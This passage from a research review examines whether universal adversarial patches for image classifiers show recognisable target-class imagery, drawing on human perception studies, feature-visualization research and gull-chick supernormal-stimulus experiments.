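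The figures near 50% partly result from the experiment's design. When two networks give opposite answers, anyone who agrees with one disagrees with the other, so the four networks had to average 50%. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. A comparison with 17 other adversarially trained networks avoids this problem, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

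Images therefore seem hardest for people to read when they exploit the quirks of a single network. If that also holds for patches, a patch optimized against five networks at once, like Brown and colleagues' sticker, should be easier to read than one optimized against a single network. Nobody has compared the two with human participants.

### Faint perturbations that sway people

People may also respond to an adversarial signal that they cannot identify, though the evidence comes from faint perturbations made for individual images, not from patches. When Elsayed and colleagues flashed perturbed photographs for less than a tenth of a second, participants became more likely to choose the class the perturbation targeted. Dujmović and colleagues point out that the effect was small, with human accuracy falling by less than 10%.

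People make more errors in general when images are flashed briefly, so it was unclear whether the effect would survive normal viewing. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelet, side by side. One copy was perturbed toward a class such as "cat" and the other toward a class such as "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which copy looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck. Because both copies showed the same photograph, any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations. A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy could not explain it either, since the right answer changed with the question.

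Participants chose the copy that matched the question on 52% of trials, more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The human effect is reliable, with 389 participants, but far too weak for anyone to name the class.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the famous panda image, even with two labels to choose from, and attributed this to the limits of human eyesight. People probably can't see a gibbon there, but Veerabadran and colleagues' results suggest that changes of about that size can still influence a choice. Similarly, a person who can't name a patch's target may still be sensitive to its content. The side-by-side method would suit patches well. An experimenter could show two unreadable patches, only one of which targets the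 toaster class, and ask which looks more like a toaster.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from networks based on self-attention, as vision transformers are. When participants had to choose between the two kinds, they more often picked the self-attention ones as closer to the target class. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people were more likely to choose the image with stronger edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). It is unknown whether people can also name the target class more easily from patches made for transformers.

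Faint changes made to attack some networks can do more than bias people's choices. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined whole-image attacks on networks with large-scale adversarial training and classed 727 of 2,629 adversarial images as invalid, based on judgments by people and GPT-4. It shows several images that could fool a person, including a horse that may look like a dog. Other surveys have asked only whether people notice an attack. Participants in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) judged whether each image was perturbed, not which class the perturbation favored.

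### Naming a patch without a list

The human test closest to universal patches was about identifying what triggers a trojan, rather than naming the target class. A trojan is an association that someone puts into a network by tampering with its training data. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. One made the network output "bullfrog" whenever a smiley emoji appeared in a photograph, and another made it output "cicada" for pictures containing a fork. They then used nine methods to produce images meant to reveal these triggers, including Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch, optimized toward the trojan's target class.

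A separate group of 100 people judged each method's images. For every trojan, they saw ten images and chose which of eight options the images resembled. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method averaged as high as 50%. Ordinary adversarial patches ranked in the middle. Casper and colleagues warn that multiple choice can make a failed method look successful, because even a noisy pattern may happen to resemble the right option more than the others. The same warning applies to Zhou and Firestone's experiments.

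Low scores in this test do not count against class imagery, since a patch that clearly showed a bullfrog would have failed if the right answer was the smiley. A follow-up competition gives some evidence that patches do come to resemble their target class. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes two entries that added a term to the optimization to keep the images from resembling the target. One team explained that the term made their method less likely to recover common features of the target class instead of the planted trigger. If such a term is useful, patches made without it probably pick up those features, though the entries measured resemblance with networks, not people. One of these entries also beat the earlier record of 49%, but its participants still chose from eight options.

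None of these studies asked people to name a universal patch without a list of labels. Zhou and Firestone's "What is this?" experiment used fooling images and gave people 48 labels to choose from. They concede that people probably could not identify the target classes without some idea of the options, but note that a network also chooses from a fixed list. That is a fair reply for comparing people with machines, but it does not show what people would see in a patch without a list.

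Dujmović and colleagues came closer to testing free naming in a preliminary study, in which 20 people wrote three labels of their own for each fooling image. The researchers used the answers to choose competing labels and did not report how often people gave the network's label.

A free-naming study would have to ask about the patch rather than the whole scene. Someone looking at the photograph patched by Metzen and colleagues could say it shows a chimpanzee and still see a ladybug in the patch. Zhou and Firestone make a related distinction between looking like something and looking as if it *is* that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. People can express this difference, but a network that must output one label cannot. The study would also need a rule for near misses, such as "metal box" for a toaster or "lizard" for a fire salamander. These answers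 would suggest that the patch shows a surface or a general shape, but they would count as failures if people had to name the exact ImageNet class.

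## Patches compared with feature visualizations

Asking people to name a patch's target shows how readable the patch is, but not why an optimization with no picture of a toaster to copy should produce anything like one. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks have learned, make such pictures deliberately through feature visualization. This method optimizes an image to excite a chosen unit or class score of a network as strongly as possible, and the image is supposed to show what that unit or score responds to. If a universal patch is a feature visualization confined to a sticker, the slots and chrome in a toaster patch might show what the network has learned about toasters. That interpretation holds only if the two procedures are similar enough and feature visualizations are themselves a good guide to the network.

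### The two objectives

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the technique to an ImageNet classifier, by their account for the first time. In general form, the visualization of class c is

x* = argmaxₓ [z_c(x) − R(x)]

where z_c(x) is the logit of class c for image x, and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural, also called a regularizer or prior. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant, with each value measured from the average training image. The picture therefore stays near that average except where a change raises the logit enough to outweigh the penalty. They started from the average image, followed the gradient, and got pictures that combine several aspects of a class in one frame.

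The patch objective has the same structure but differs in almost every term:

| | Feature visualization of a class | Universal adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels the search can change | The whole canvas | One region, about 5% of the image in ImageNet-Patch |
| Quantity it raises | The target logit | The log-probability of the target class |
| Rest of the image | None | Photographs of other things |
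| Random shifts, rotations and resizing | None in 2013, small ones in later versions | Large ones |
| Penalty on the picture | Nearly always | Usually none |

Maximizing the target's probability, unlike maximizing its logit, also rewards lowering the logits of other classes. The log-probability of target t is z_t − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its slope is 1 − Pr(t) for the target logit and −Pr(j) for the logit of any other class j. When a classifier gives banana about 98% of the probability and toaster the rest, both slopes have a size of 0.98, so raising the toaster logit slightly helps as much as lowering the banana logit by the same amount. A patch can therefore succeed partly by lowering the banana logit, which requires no toaster features.

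Simonyan and colleagues maximized the logit because a class's probability can also be raised by lowering the scores of other classes. When they maximized the probability instead, the class was less prominent in the images. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) also reports better-looking images from logits, but mentions another possible reason: optimizing through the softmax function may simply be harder. Either way, a patch optimized for probability could look less like its target than a visualization does, even if both exploit the same network in similar ways.

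Random backgrounds probably make suppression less useful, because lowering the banana logit helps only in scenes where banana is a likely prediction, whereas evidence for the target helps in every scene. The probability objective also gives little reason to strengthen the patch in scenes where it already works. At 99% toaster, the slope for the toaster logit is only 0.01. The slope of the logit objective doesn't shrink this way, so optimization keeps exaggerating the target's features until the penalty outweighs the gain. This follows from the formulas, but neither group measured it on patches.

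### Keeping the picture from turning into noise

Feature visualization fails without a penalty. Olah and colleagues get an image full of fine speckle, high-frequency patterns that the network responds to strongly but that do not occur in real life. A long enough search tends to bring out some of what the unit detects, but the speckle dominates. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. They trace part of the problem to layers that skip or merge pixels, which imprint a checkerboard pattern on the gradient.

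They sort the remedies into three families, each with a counterpart among patches. One, frequency penalization, discourages differences between neighboring pixels or blurs the image at every step. The smoothness penalty in *TRAP* and the low-frequency constraint of Metzen and colleagues do the same for patches. But blurring also removes real edges, so a patch made this way may understate how much a network relies on fine detail.

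Learned priors restrict the search to images that a generator network can produce. They give the most photorealistic visualizations, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether content came from the network under study or from the prior. This problem is extreme in Doan and colleagues' flower patches, because the petals came from the generator.

The third family, transformation robustness, randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, which favors patterns that still work after these changes. This technique is also called expectation over transformation. Olah and colleagues shifted the canvas by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Pintor and colleagues' patches had to work under rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels.

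The averaging that lets the sticker of Brown and colleagues work from any position is also a standard way to make feature visualizations readable. This is the best reason to expect some class imagery in a patch whose objective does not require it. Averaging over photographs may also make class imagery more likely, since universal perturbations become more recognizable when they are optimized over more images.

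### Stripes, blobs and texture

A small calculation shows why averaging over positions favors coarse patterns. Suppose a network detected a pattern with a fixed template, a row of weights that stays at one place in the image, and that the response is the average of weight times pixel value. One template consists of one-pixel stripes, with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. The other is a blob of eight neighboring weights of +1. Give each template a matching pattern, then shift the pattern sideways by 0 to 3 pixels:

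| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel stripes | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Eight-pixel blob | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.81 |

A one-pixel shift moves every light stripe onto a dark one and reverses the response, but the blob still overlaps seven-eighths of its template. When the response is averaged over shifts, the stripes' responses cancel and the blob keeps most of its possible score, so optimizing the average favors the blob.

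The shifts used for real patches show a limit of the example. Over shifts of up to 68 pixels to either side, the eight-pixel blob averages only about 0.06. A blob would have to be about 180 pixels wide to average 0.81, but Pintor and colleagues' patches are 50 pixels wide. If networks worked like fixed templates, patches that small could hardly work.

Convolutional networks instead slide the same small filter across the whole image, and many then pool the responses, for example by keeping the largest one in each neighborhood. When a shift makes the stripe filter respond with −1 at one position, it responds with +1 at the next position over, so the largest response is +1 for every shift. Networks that set negative responses to zero and then average over positions give 0.5 for every shift. Fine texture can therefore remain effective under random placement, as long as the network responds to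 it wherever it appears.

Resizing and rotation do more damage to fine texture. Halving the image by averaging neighboring pixels turns one-pixel stripes into flat gray, while the eight-pixel blob only shrinks to four pixels. Turning a 50-pixel square by 22.5 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 10 pixels and tilts every stripe, so a filter for upright stripes responds less. The textures most likely to survive have features several pixels wide and look similar from different angles, like the blotches of a fire salamander.

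These transformations move the patch as one piece, so they don't scramble the arrangement of its parts. A toaster's slots stay above its lever wherever the sticker is placed. Whether a patch shows a whole object or scattered parts therefore depends on how much the arrangement raises the network's score for the target class.

### Repeated parts in fooling images

The fooling images that Zhou and Firestone's participants had to label provide some evidence about arrangement. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made them with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the algorithm stores the image that has so far received the highest confidence from AlexNet. It then alters a random stored image and replaces the stored image of every class for which the altered version gets a higher confidence. These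 images fill the whole canvas, so they are closer to feature visualizations than to patches.

The network's confidence depended heavily on how the algorithm represented an image. When the algorithm altered pixels one by one, median confidence after 20,000 generations was 21.6%, though images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When a small network computed each pixel's color from its coordinates, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition, median confidence reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations. A starfish image combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water, and a baseball image had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues write that people would not name these classes unprompted but, once told the label, can often see why the network chose it.

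Many images repeated one element, such as a remote control's buttons. To test whether the image generator alone caused this, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand. The network's confidence fell slightly for many images. Photographs rarely show remote controls with so many buttons, so a network that had learned a remote control's overall shape should have become more confident with fewer buttons. The researchers concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects.

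That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test. The drops were small, and the test shows that extra copies help, but the network may also give some weight to shape. Still, the result suggests that if copies of a part add to the score and their arrangement counts for little, optimizing a patch that covers only a twentieth of the frame need not produce a complete toaster.

Nguyen and colleagues also followed the gradient directly, much as Simonyan and colleagues had, but continued until the network was 99.99% confident. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable. Adding a regularizer made them more recognizable but slightly lowered the confidence. An attacker has no reason to accept lower confidence unless the regularizer also makes the patch work in more scenes.

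Images that several networks classified the same way were not always recognizable to people either. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks, they still found fooling images with at least 90% confidence for 231 classes. Training a patch against five networks, as Brown and colleagues did, may therefore make it transfer better without making it much easier to recognize.

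### Clearer pictures from adversarially trained networks

The network itself can also supply the restraint that a penalty usually provides. Adversarial training, the defense that Metzen and colleagues adapted to patches, minimizes the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

minimize E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

Here x is a photograph, y its label, L the loss and δ a change to the image. Δ is the set of allowed changes, usually ones too faint for people to notice. A network trained this way cannot rely much on patterns that a faint change can create or erase.

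Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a robust ResNet-50 and then changed images to raise its score for a chosen class, without a smoothness penalty or a generator network. The results look like pictures of that class, and the examples in the paper are random samples, not a selection of the best. When they started from a photograph of something else, the image also changed visibly toward the chosen class.

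Part of the generated pictures' resemblance to their class comes from the starting image. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues drew the start from a random distribution fitted to photographs of that class, so the typical colors were present before optimization. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, maximizing single units in the layer just before the class scores, starting from various photographs and from noise. In adversarially trained networks, maximizing a unit produced the same recognizable concept from every start, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. In standard networks, the images often still resembled the starting image or showed abstract patterns.

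*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) puts the contrast more strongly, describing the changes from standard classifiers as imperceptible and meaningless. Patches are an exception, since Brown and colleagues made their sticker using standard networks. This is probably because the search for a patch averages over positions, sizes and scenes, and can change pixels by any amount.

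Santurkar and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to making a patch. They blanked out a region of a photograph and let the search refill it so as to raise the score of the photograph's class, with a penalty on changes anywhere else:

x̂ = argminₓ′ L(x′, y) + λ‖(x − x′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

The mask m equals one in the blank region, as in the patch formula. The refilled regions looked much like the missing content, and even the failures usually looked plausible. These regions are localized images with recognizable content, optimized for a class score. Unlike a universal patch, each has to fit only one photograph, in one position, and the surroundings already show the right class.

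These results suggest that a patch optimized against an adversarially trained network should contain clearer class imagery. But Metzen and colleagues found that patches against their best-defended network were uninterpretable. The difference may come from Δ, the set of perturbations used in training. Santurkar and colleagues' network became insensitive to faint perturbations, which leaves visible class features as the main way to change its output. Metzen and colleagues trained theirs to resist small pasted pictures, so a patch can't rely on visible class features either.

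A network can classify an image confidently even if the image is not realistic. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet samples did better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score (259.0 against 233.1), which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to their samples being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between networks.

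### From likeness to meaning

Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates the things that cause a network's response from those that merely accompany them in photographs. But a single optimized image can easily mislead, as one of their own examples shows. One unit's visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. When they optimized several different images for the unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The photographs that strongly activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. Similarly, even if a patch looks like a feature visualization of "toaster", someone with only that patch could wrongly conclude that the network's response depends on the slots.

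*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a visualization can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. The researchers added a few units to a trained Inception-V1, including a small classifier that distinguished photographs from images made by feature visualization with 99.49% accuracy. One altered unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but for synthetic images it passed on the response of a donut unit, so its visualization showed a donut. Altering the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method uses no such classifier and relies on visualizations exciting units far more than photographs do. It gave all 512 units of a ResNet-50 layer nearly the same visualization and left accuracy unchanged.

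Both tricks require tampering with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception-V1. If a visualization of "cat" showed how the network recognizes cats, it should excite roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured how similar the two patterns of activity were in each layer, on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The network therefore reached a high cat score for the visualization largely through different processing from the kind it uses for photographs of cats.

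This is the most serious objection to reading a patch as the network's picture of its target. The measurement was made on whole-canvas visualizations, and a patch might do better because it has to work among real photographs. It might also do worse, because its objective usually doesn't penalize unnatural pixels.

Geirhos and colleagues add a mathematical argument. A feature visualization approximates the input at which a function is largest, and knowing a function's maximum helps little in predicting its other values. If a unit's response runs from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every photograph is never off by more than 0.5. They prove that, without strong assumptions about the network, no method that uses the visualizations of the unit's highest and lowest responses can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether a photograph's response is closer to 1 or to 0. Such guarantees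 are possible only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line in one variable.

A theorem about worst cases does not show that visualizations of actual networks are uninformative. A universal patch gives slightly more information than a single maximum because its effect holds across many scenes. But all those scenes contain the patch, so they don't establish how the network handles a real toaster. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore, not to confirm. Researchers used the Activation Atlas, a map of many visualizations, in this way to find possible attacks that they could then test.

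*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much visualizations help people in practice. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly excite some part of Inception-V1, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing gives 50%. Ten participants were right 82% of the time with Olah and colleagues' visualizations as examples, and 92% with ordinary photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was wider, at 72% and 91%. With just one strongly exciting image, which is closest to the situation of someone looking at a patch, participants were right about 65% of the time with a visualization and 73% with a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people.

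The design somewhat favors photographs, because the images to be judged were also photographs that produce extreme activations in the unit. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of a network mainly concern its behavior on natural images. That is fair for most uses, but it leaves open whether visualizations are the better guide to synthetic stimuli such as patches.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) directly tested Olah and colleagues' claim about causes. They covered a square of a photograph in one of two places and asked people which version would excite a given unit more. Someone who knew that the unit responds to a dog's eye and not its whole face would know which square matters. Participants who saw visualizations were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw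 no examples and 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs or other kinds of examples. The visualizations helped a little, but there was no sign that they isolate causes better than photographs do.

Newer feature visualization methods produce more readable pictures. *VITAL* (2025) steers the optimization toward the statistics of real images, and in a study with 58 volunteers its pictures did better than those of earlier methods in almost all comparisons. Matching real images more closely should make a picture easier to recognize, but some of the gain may come from the images that guided the search, as with any learned prior.

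Casper and colleagues had already tested how well patches and feature visualizations expose planted trojans. They used several kinds of visualization, some aimed at the target class and others at units inside the network, and these also revealed fewer than half of the triggers on average. In that test, the researchers knew what the triggers were. There is no known answer to check an ordinary toaster patch against, so its resemblance to a visualization can suggest what the network uses but cannot confirm it.

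## Patches as supernormal stimuli

One of Geirhos and colleagues' tricks worked because optimized images can excite a unit far more than photographs do. Decades earlier, biologists had found a similar effect in animals, which respond more strongly to some artificial stimuli, called supernormal stimuli, than to the natural ones they stand in for. If a universal patch is a supernormal stimulus, the toaster patch draws a stronger "toaster" response than a real toaster because it contains a toaster's cues in a stronger form. That would explain why some patches resemble their targets and why an ordinary photograph of the target makes a poor patch.

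### Gull chicks and the red rod

A hungry gull chick pecks at the bill of its parent, which then regurgitates food. Herring gull chicks aim at a red patch on the lower half of the yellow bill. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) defended the working hypothesis that conspicuous, specialized body structures serve as signals between animals. In 1950, he and Perdeck published experiments on which features of the parent make chicks peck. They showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads, some of which drew more pecks. One of these had a long, thin bill, according to Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*. The strongest stimulus was a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, and it hardly looked like a gull.

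The original reports of the herring gull study warrant some caution. Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test of the supernormal effect. Carel ten Cate also compared Tinbergen's later accounts of the study with the original data and documented how those accounts changed over the years, according to the abstract of his paper reproduced in Machteld (2013).

A later repeat, Ross-Smith's *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), provides better evidence. She hatched eggs of a related species in an incubator, so the chicks had never seen a parent, then showed models to 31 of them and counted pecks over 30 seconds. A flat card model of an adult's head drew 17.13 pecks on average, while a red rod with three white stripes drew 21.74, about a quarter more.

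Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembles a parent's bill as a chick first sees it, from below, where the bill looks narrow and the red spot long. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the head from below. The model drew only 16.23 pecks, no more than the ordinary head, so the rod's effect probably does not come from resembling this view.

In another experiment, she gave model heads one feature of the rod at a time:

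| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain head | 10.41 |
| Head with the rod's thinness | 10.50 |
| Head with the rod's length | 11.05 |
| Head with the rod's red color | 13.94 |
| Head with the rod's white stripes | 17.09 |
| Complete rod | 20.91 |

Separately, the four features add about 0.1, 0.6, 3.5 and 6.7 pecks to the plain head's score. Their total of about 11 is close to the 10.5 pecks that the complete rod scores above the plain head. The chicks seem to respond to separate cues and sum them, even when there is no head or eye.

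The rod's advantage also depended on what else the chicks saw. When Ross-Smith removed one feature of the rod at a time instead, the plain head drew 20.09 pecks, almost as many as the complete rod's 21.95. She suspects that a run of very attractive models had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. Earlier images do not affect a classifier's output in this way, because its weights stay fixed after training.

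### Exaggeration and mimicry

A mimic works by copying a feature of something else, and the copy stays within the feature's natural range. Such animals inspired the attacks on classifiers in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021). The eyespots on a ringlet butterfly's wings stun different predators against different backgrounds. The mimic octopus copies the patterning of a banded sea snake but not its shape, and a ResNet-50 labeled a photograph of the octopus as a sea snake.

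An eyespot is mimicry if it affects predators about as much as a real eye would, and supernormal if it draws a stronger reaction because it is larger or bolder than any real eye. Ross-Smith gives a natural example of exaggeration, the cuckoo chick, whose large, colorful mouth and intense begging calls stimulate the birds that raise it more than their own chicks do.

Eyespots may not be a clear case of mimicry, either. Casper and colleagues cite Stevens and Ruxton's *Do animal eyespots really mimic eyes?* A predator might recoil from any large, high-contrast mark, whether or not it resembles an eye.

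A toaster patch might mimic toasters, with chrome and slots about as toaster-like as those in photographs. It might instead exaggerate those features, or contain a pattern that triggers the classifier's toaster response but has little to do with toasters.

### The argument in three premises

Brown and colleagues suggested that patches are "much more salient than objects in the real world". This is an early form of the supernormal explanation, though they did not use the word "supernormal". Salience alone does not explain why the new label is "toaster" and not "orange", but an exaggerated toaster cue would.

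Brown and colleagues also predicted that systems labeling each object or region in a scene separately would label the patch a toaster and treat the rest of the image as before. They did not test this, but the test would be informative, because a patch that works partly by suppressing the evidence for a banana should also disturb the label of the banana next to it.

In full, the supernormal argument has three premises:

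1. The classifier responds to separate cues and not to whole objects.
2. Its response to a cue keeps rising when the cue goes beyond the range found in photographs.
3. The patch contains cues that the optimization has exaggerated in this way.

If all three are true, a small patch can outweigh a real object without showing a complete one.

The evidence that classifiers respond to separate cues is fairly good. In Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, extra copies of one part often raised the classifier's confidence, and a classifier gave the mimic octopus the snake's label because of its markings. Neither result rules out some sensitivity to shape, but the argument needs only that cues can raise the score without the rest of the object.

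A small example shows why a response might keep rising. Suppose a classifier had to separate toasters from loaves of bread by shininess alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that toasters in the training photographs are near 0.6 and loaves near 0.4. One rule that works is

z_toaster − z_loaf = 10 · (s − 0.5)

where s is the shininess. A typical toaster gets a difference of 1, which softmax turns into a 73% probability of "toaster". A surface with a shininess of 1, which no training photograph contained, gets 5, or more than 99%. The training photographs gave the classifier no reason to lower its score for things that are shinier than toasters.

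Animals that learn to tell stimuli apart behave similarly. For example, an animal rewarded for responding to one color of light but not another then responds most to a color past the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers treat peak shift and supernormal responses as essentially the same. Peak shift is the closer comparison for classifiers because a network learns its cues by separating labeled examples, whereas chicks peck at the rod without training.

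The comparison with animals also suggests that strengthening a cue helps only up to a point. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* varied the size of the spot on a dummy head within its natural range and found that it strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged. But when Ross-Smith tested rods of different diameters on 54 chicks, pecks rose from 13.30 for a rod 1 millimeter thick to about 18.6 for rods of 3 and 4.5 millimeters, then fell to 15.66 at 12 millimeters.

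A real network has many layers between the pixels and the logits, and its response to a cue could flatten or fall in the same way. The premise probably holds for some cues over some range, and would need checking for each one. Optimization would tend to stop near the best value instead of pushing a cue as far as the pixels allow.

The claim that patches contain exaggerated cues has the least direct support. Metzen and colleagues recognized fire salamander texture in one patch, so at least some patches contain cues associated with their target. But this does not show that the texture is stronger in the patch than in photographs of salamanders. To show that, someone would have to measure the cue in the patch and compare it with its range in photographs.

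The small size of patches gives an indirect reason to expect something unusually strong in them. Some networks, including ResNet-50, average their responses over positions in the image before computing the class scores. Suppose that each position in a toaster photograph contributes 10 points for toaster over banana, and each position in a banana photograph contributes 10 points the other way. If a shrunken toaster photograph covers one-sixteenth of the banana photograph, the average is

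(1/16) · 10 − (15/16) · 10 = −8.75

and banana wins easily. For toaster to win, each position under the patch would have to contribute more than 150 points, or 15 times as much as a real toaster. The real factor is probably smaller, because objects rarely fill the frame and positions just outside the patch also respond to what is in it. Still, a patch that works from a small area must produce a response well above that of a typical photograph, whatever cues it uses.

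### Photographs in place of patches

The direct tests compare patches with photographs of the target class. The earliest, by Brown and colleagues, used a photograph of a toaster. According to BBC News' *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech*, the patch consistently worked once it filled at least 10% of the scene, while the photograph was much less likely to work even at larger sizes.

BBC News also reported that the team made its patterns by "sampling hundreds of photographs of the appliance", but the paper's method uses photographs only as backgrounds. The difference matters because a blend of toaster photographs would be little evidence of what the network responds to.

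Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with universal patches for many target classes, each patch a quarter of the image's width and height. For comparison, they pasted in randomly chosen photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size, and the network's mean confidence in that class was 0.0024. It was 0.0018 when they used pieces cut from the centers of such photographs. An even split across the 1,000 classes would give each class 0.001, so the photographs hardly affected the classifier's confidence.

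The shrunken-photograph baseline keeps the whole object but makes its surface texture much finer, while the crop baseline keeps the texture at its usual size but loses most of the outline. Both failed, so neither a miniature of the object nor a sample of its surface is usually enough.

Casper and colleagues printed ten of their patches, photographed each next to nine different objects, and got a mean confidence of 0.312 in the target class, about 130 times that of the shrunken photographs. This overstates the typical advantage, because these were the ten strongest of 100 patches. But the patches also had to survive printing and photography, which the baseline photographs did not.

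### The best photograph

These tests compare patches optimized for strength with unselected photographs. A toaster picture chosen at random may show the toaster from an odd angle or against a distracting kitchen background. Ross-Smith's experiments likewise compared the rod with a single card head, not with the most attractive parent in the colony.

The mean confidence of 0.0024 limits how many photographs could have worked as patches. No confidence can be below zero, so at most 0.48% of the photographs could have averaged 50% or more across scenes. ImageNet has about 1,200 training photographs per class, so if the same limit applied to all of them, up to five in each class could still work as patches, and a test with random samples would probably miss them.

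There are reasons to think such photographs or pieces of photographs exist. For example, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues' unoptimized textures misled a classifier. Casper and colleagues' trojan experiments included a search for natural features that work as adversarial examples, but the scores from people do not measure how strong the best natural image is compared with an optimized patch.

A thorough search of photographs would help test the supernormal explanation. If the best photograph did as well as a patch, the patch's cues could all lie within the natural range, and the patch would be closer to a mimic of an unusually effective toaster. If the patch still did much better than thousands of photographs, at every size and crop, its strength would have to come from something that photographs lack.

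### Stronger cues or different ones

A patch feature that photographs lack is not necessarily a stronger form of a natural cue, as the gull experiments show. White stripes were the most powerful feature of the rod, but a real gull's bill has no white stripes to exaggerate. Ross-Smith found some support for the idea that the stripes make the rod look like food, such as the segmented worms and small fish that parents feed young chicks. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chicks' nervous systems.

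Ross-Smith also describes Conover and Miller's finding that chicks called out to realistic head models but were relatively quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Conover and Miller concluded that the chicks took the rods for food. If so, the rod drew more pecks than a parent's head without being a better version of the head. A patch could similarly get a high toaster score from cues largely unrelated to the ones that usually raise the score in images of toasters.

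Casper and colleagues' results offer some evidence that some adversarial patches do more than exaggerate the target's features. For their comparison, they kept only patches that the ResNet-50 did not classify as the target when shown alone. Many of these patches still produced the target class when pasted into photographs. A patch that simply exaggerated the target's features should have worked in both settings, and perhaps better when it filled the frame.

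One patch that targets "pufferfish" looks like a crane, and the network classifies it as a crane when it fills the frame, but its patterning and coloring also resemble a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suggest that when the patch shrinks, the crane's fine details fade and the pufferfish-like coloring becomes more prominent. If so, the patch does contain cues for the target class, but they work because they appear at a suitable size, not necessarily because they are stronger than in a real pufferfish.

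These patches are unusual because they were filtered. Casper and colleagues designed most of their methods to disguise the target, and they generated new patches until 250 from each method passed the filter. Patches made in the style of Brown and colleagues failed more often than those from most other methods, so the network often labeled them as the target on their own. This better fits the supernormal explanation.

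### Images that drive visual neurons

Neuroscientists have made similar comparisons for cells in the visual system. In 2019, Ponce and colleagues and Bashivan and colleagues each reported synthetic images that activated visual neurons in monkeys more strongly than natural images did. Ponce and colleagues used the neurons' responses to guide the search for better images, while Bashivan and colleagues designed theirs with a neural network that models the visual system. These results make it more plausible that a response can exceed its natural maximum, since they show that the effect is not limited to artificial networks.

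An image is supernormal for a neuron if it raises the neuron's firing rate above the rate for natural images. A universal patch has to do more, because it must make one class score exceed 999 others in scenes that contain strong evidence for a different class. It can do this partly by lowering the other scores, whereas an image meant to excite a single cell has no other scores to lower.

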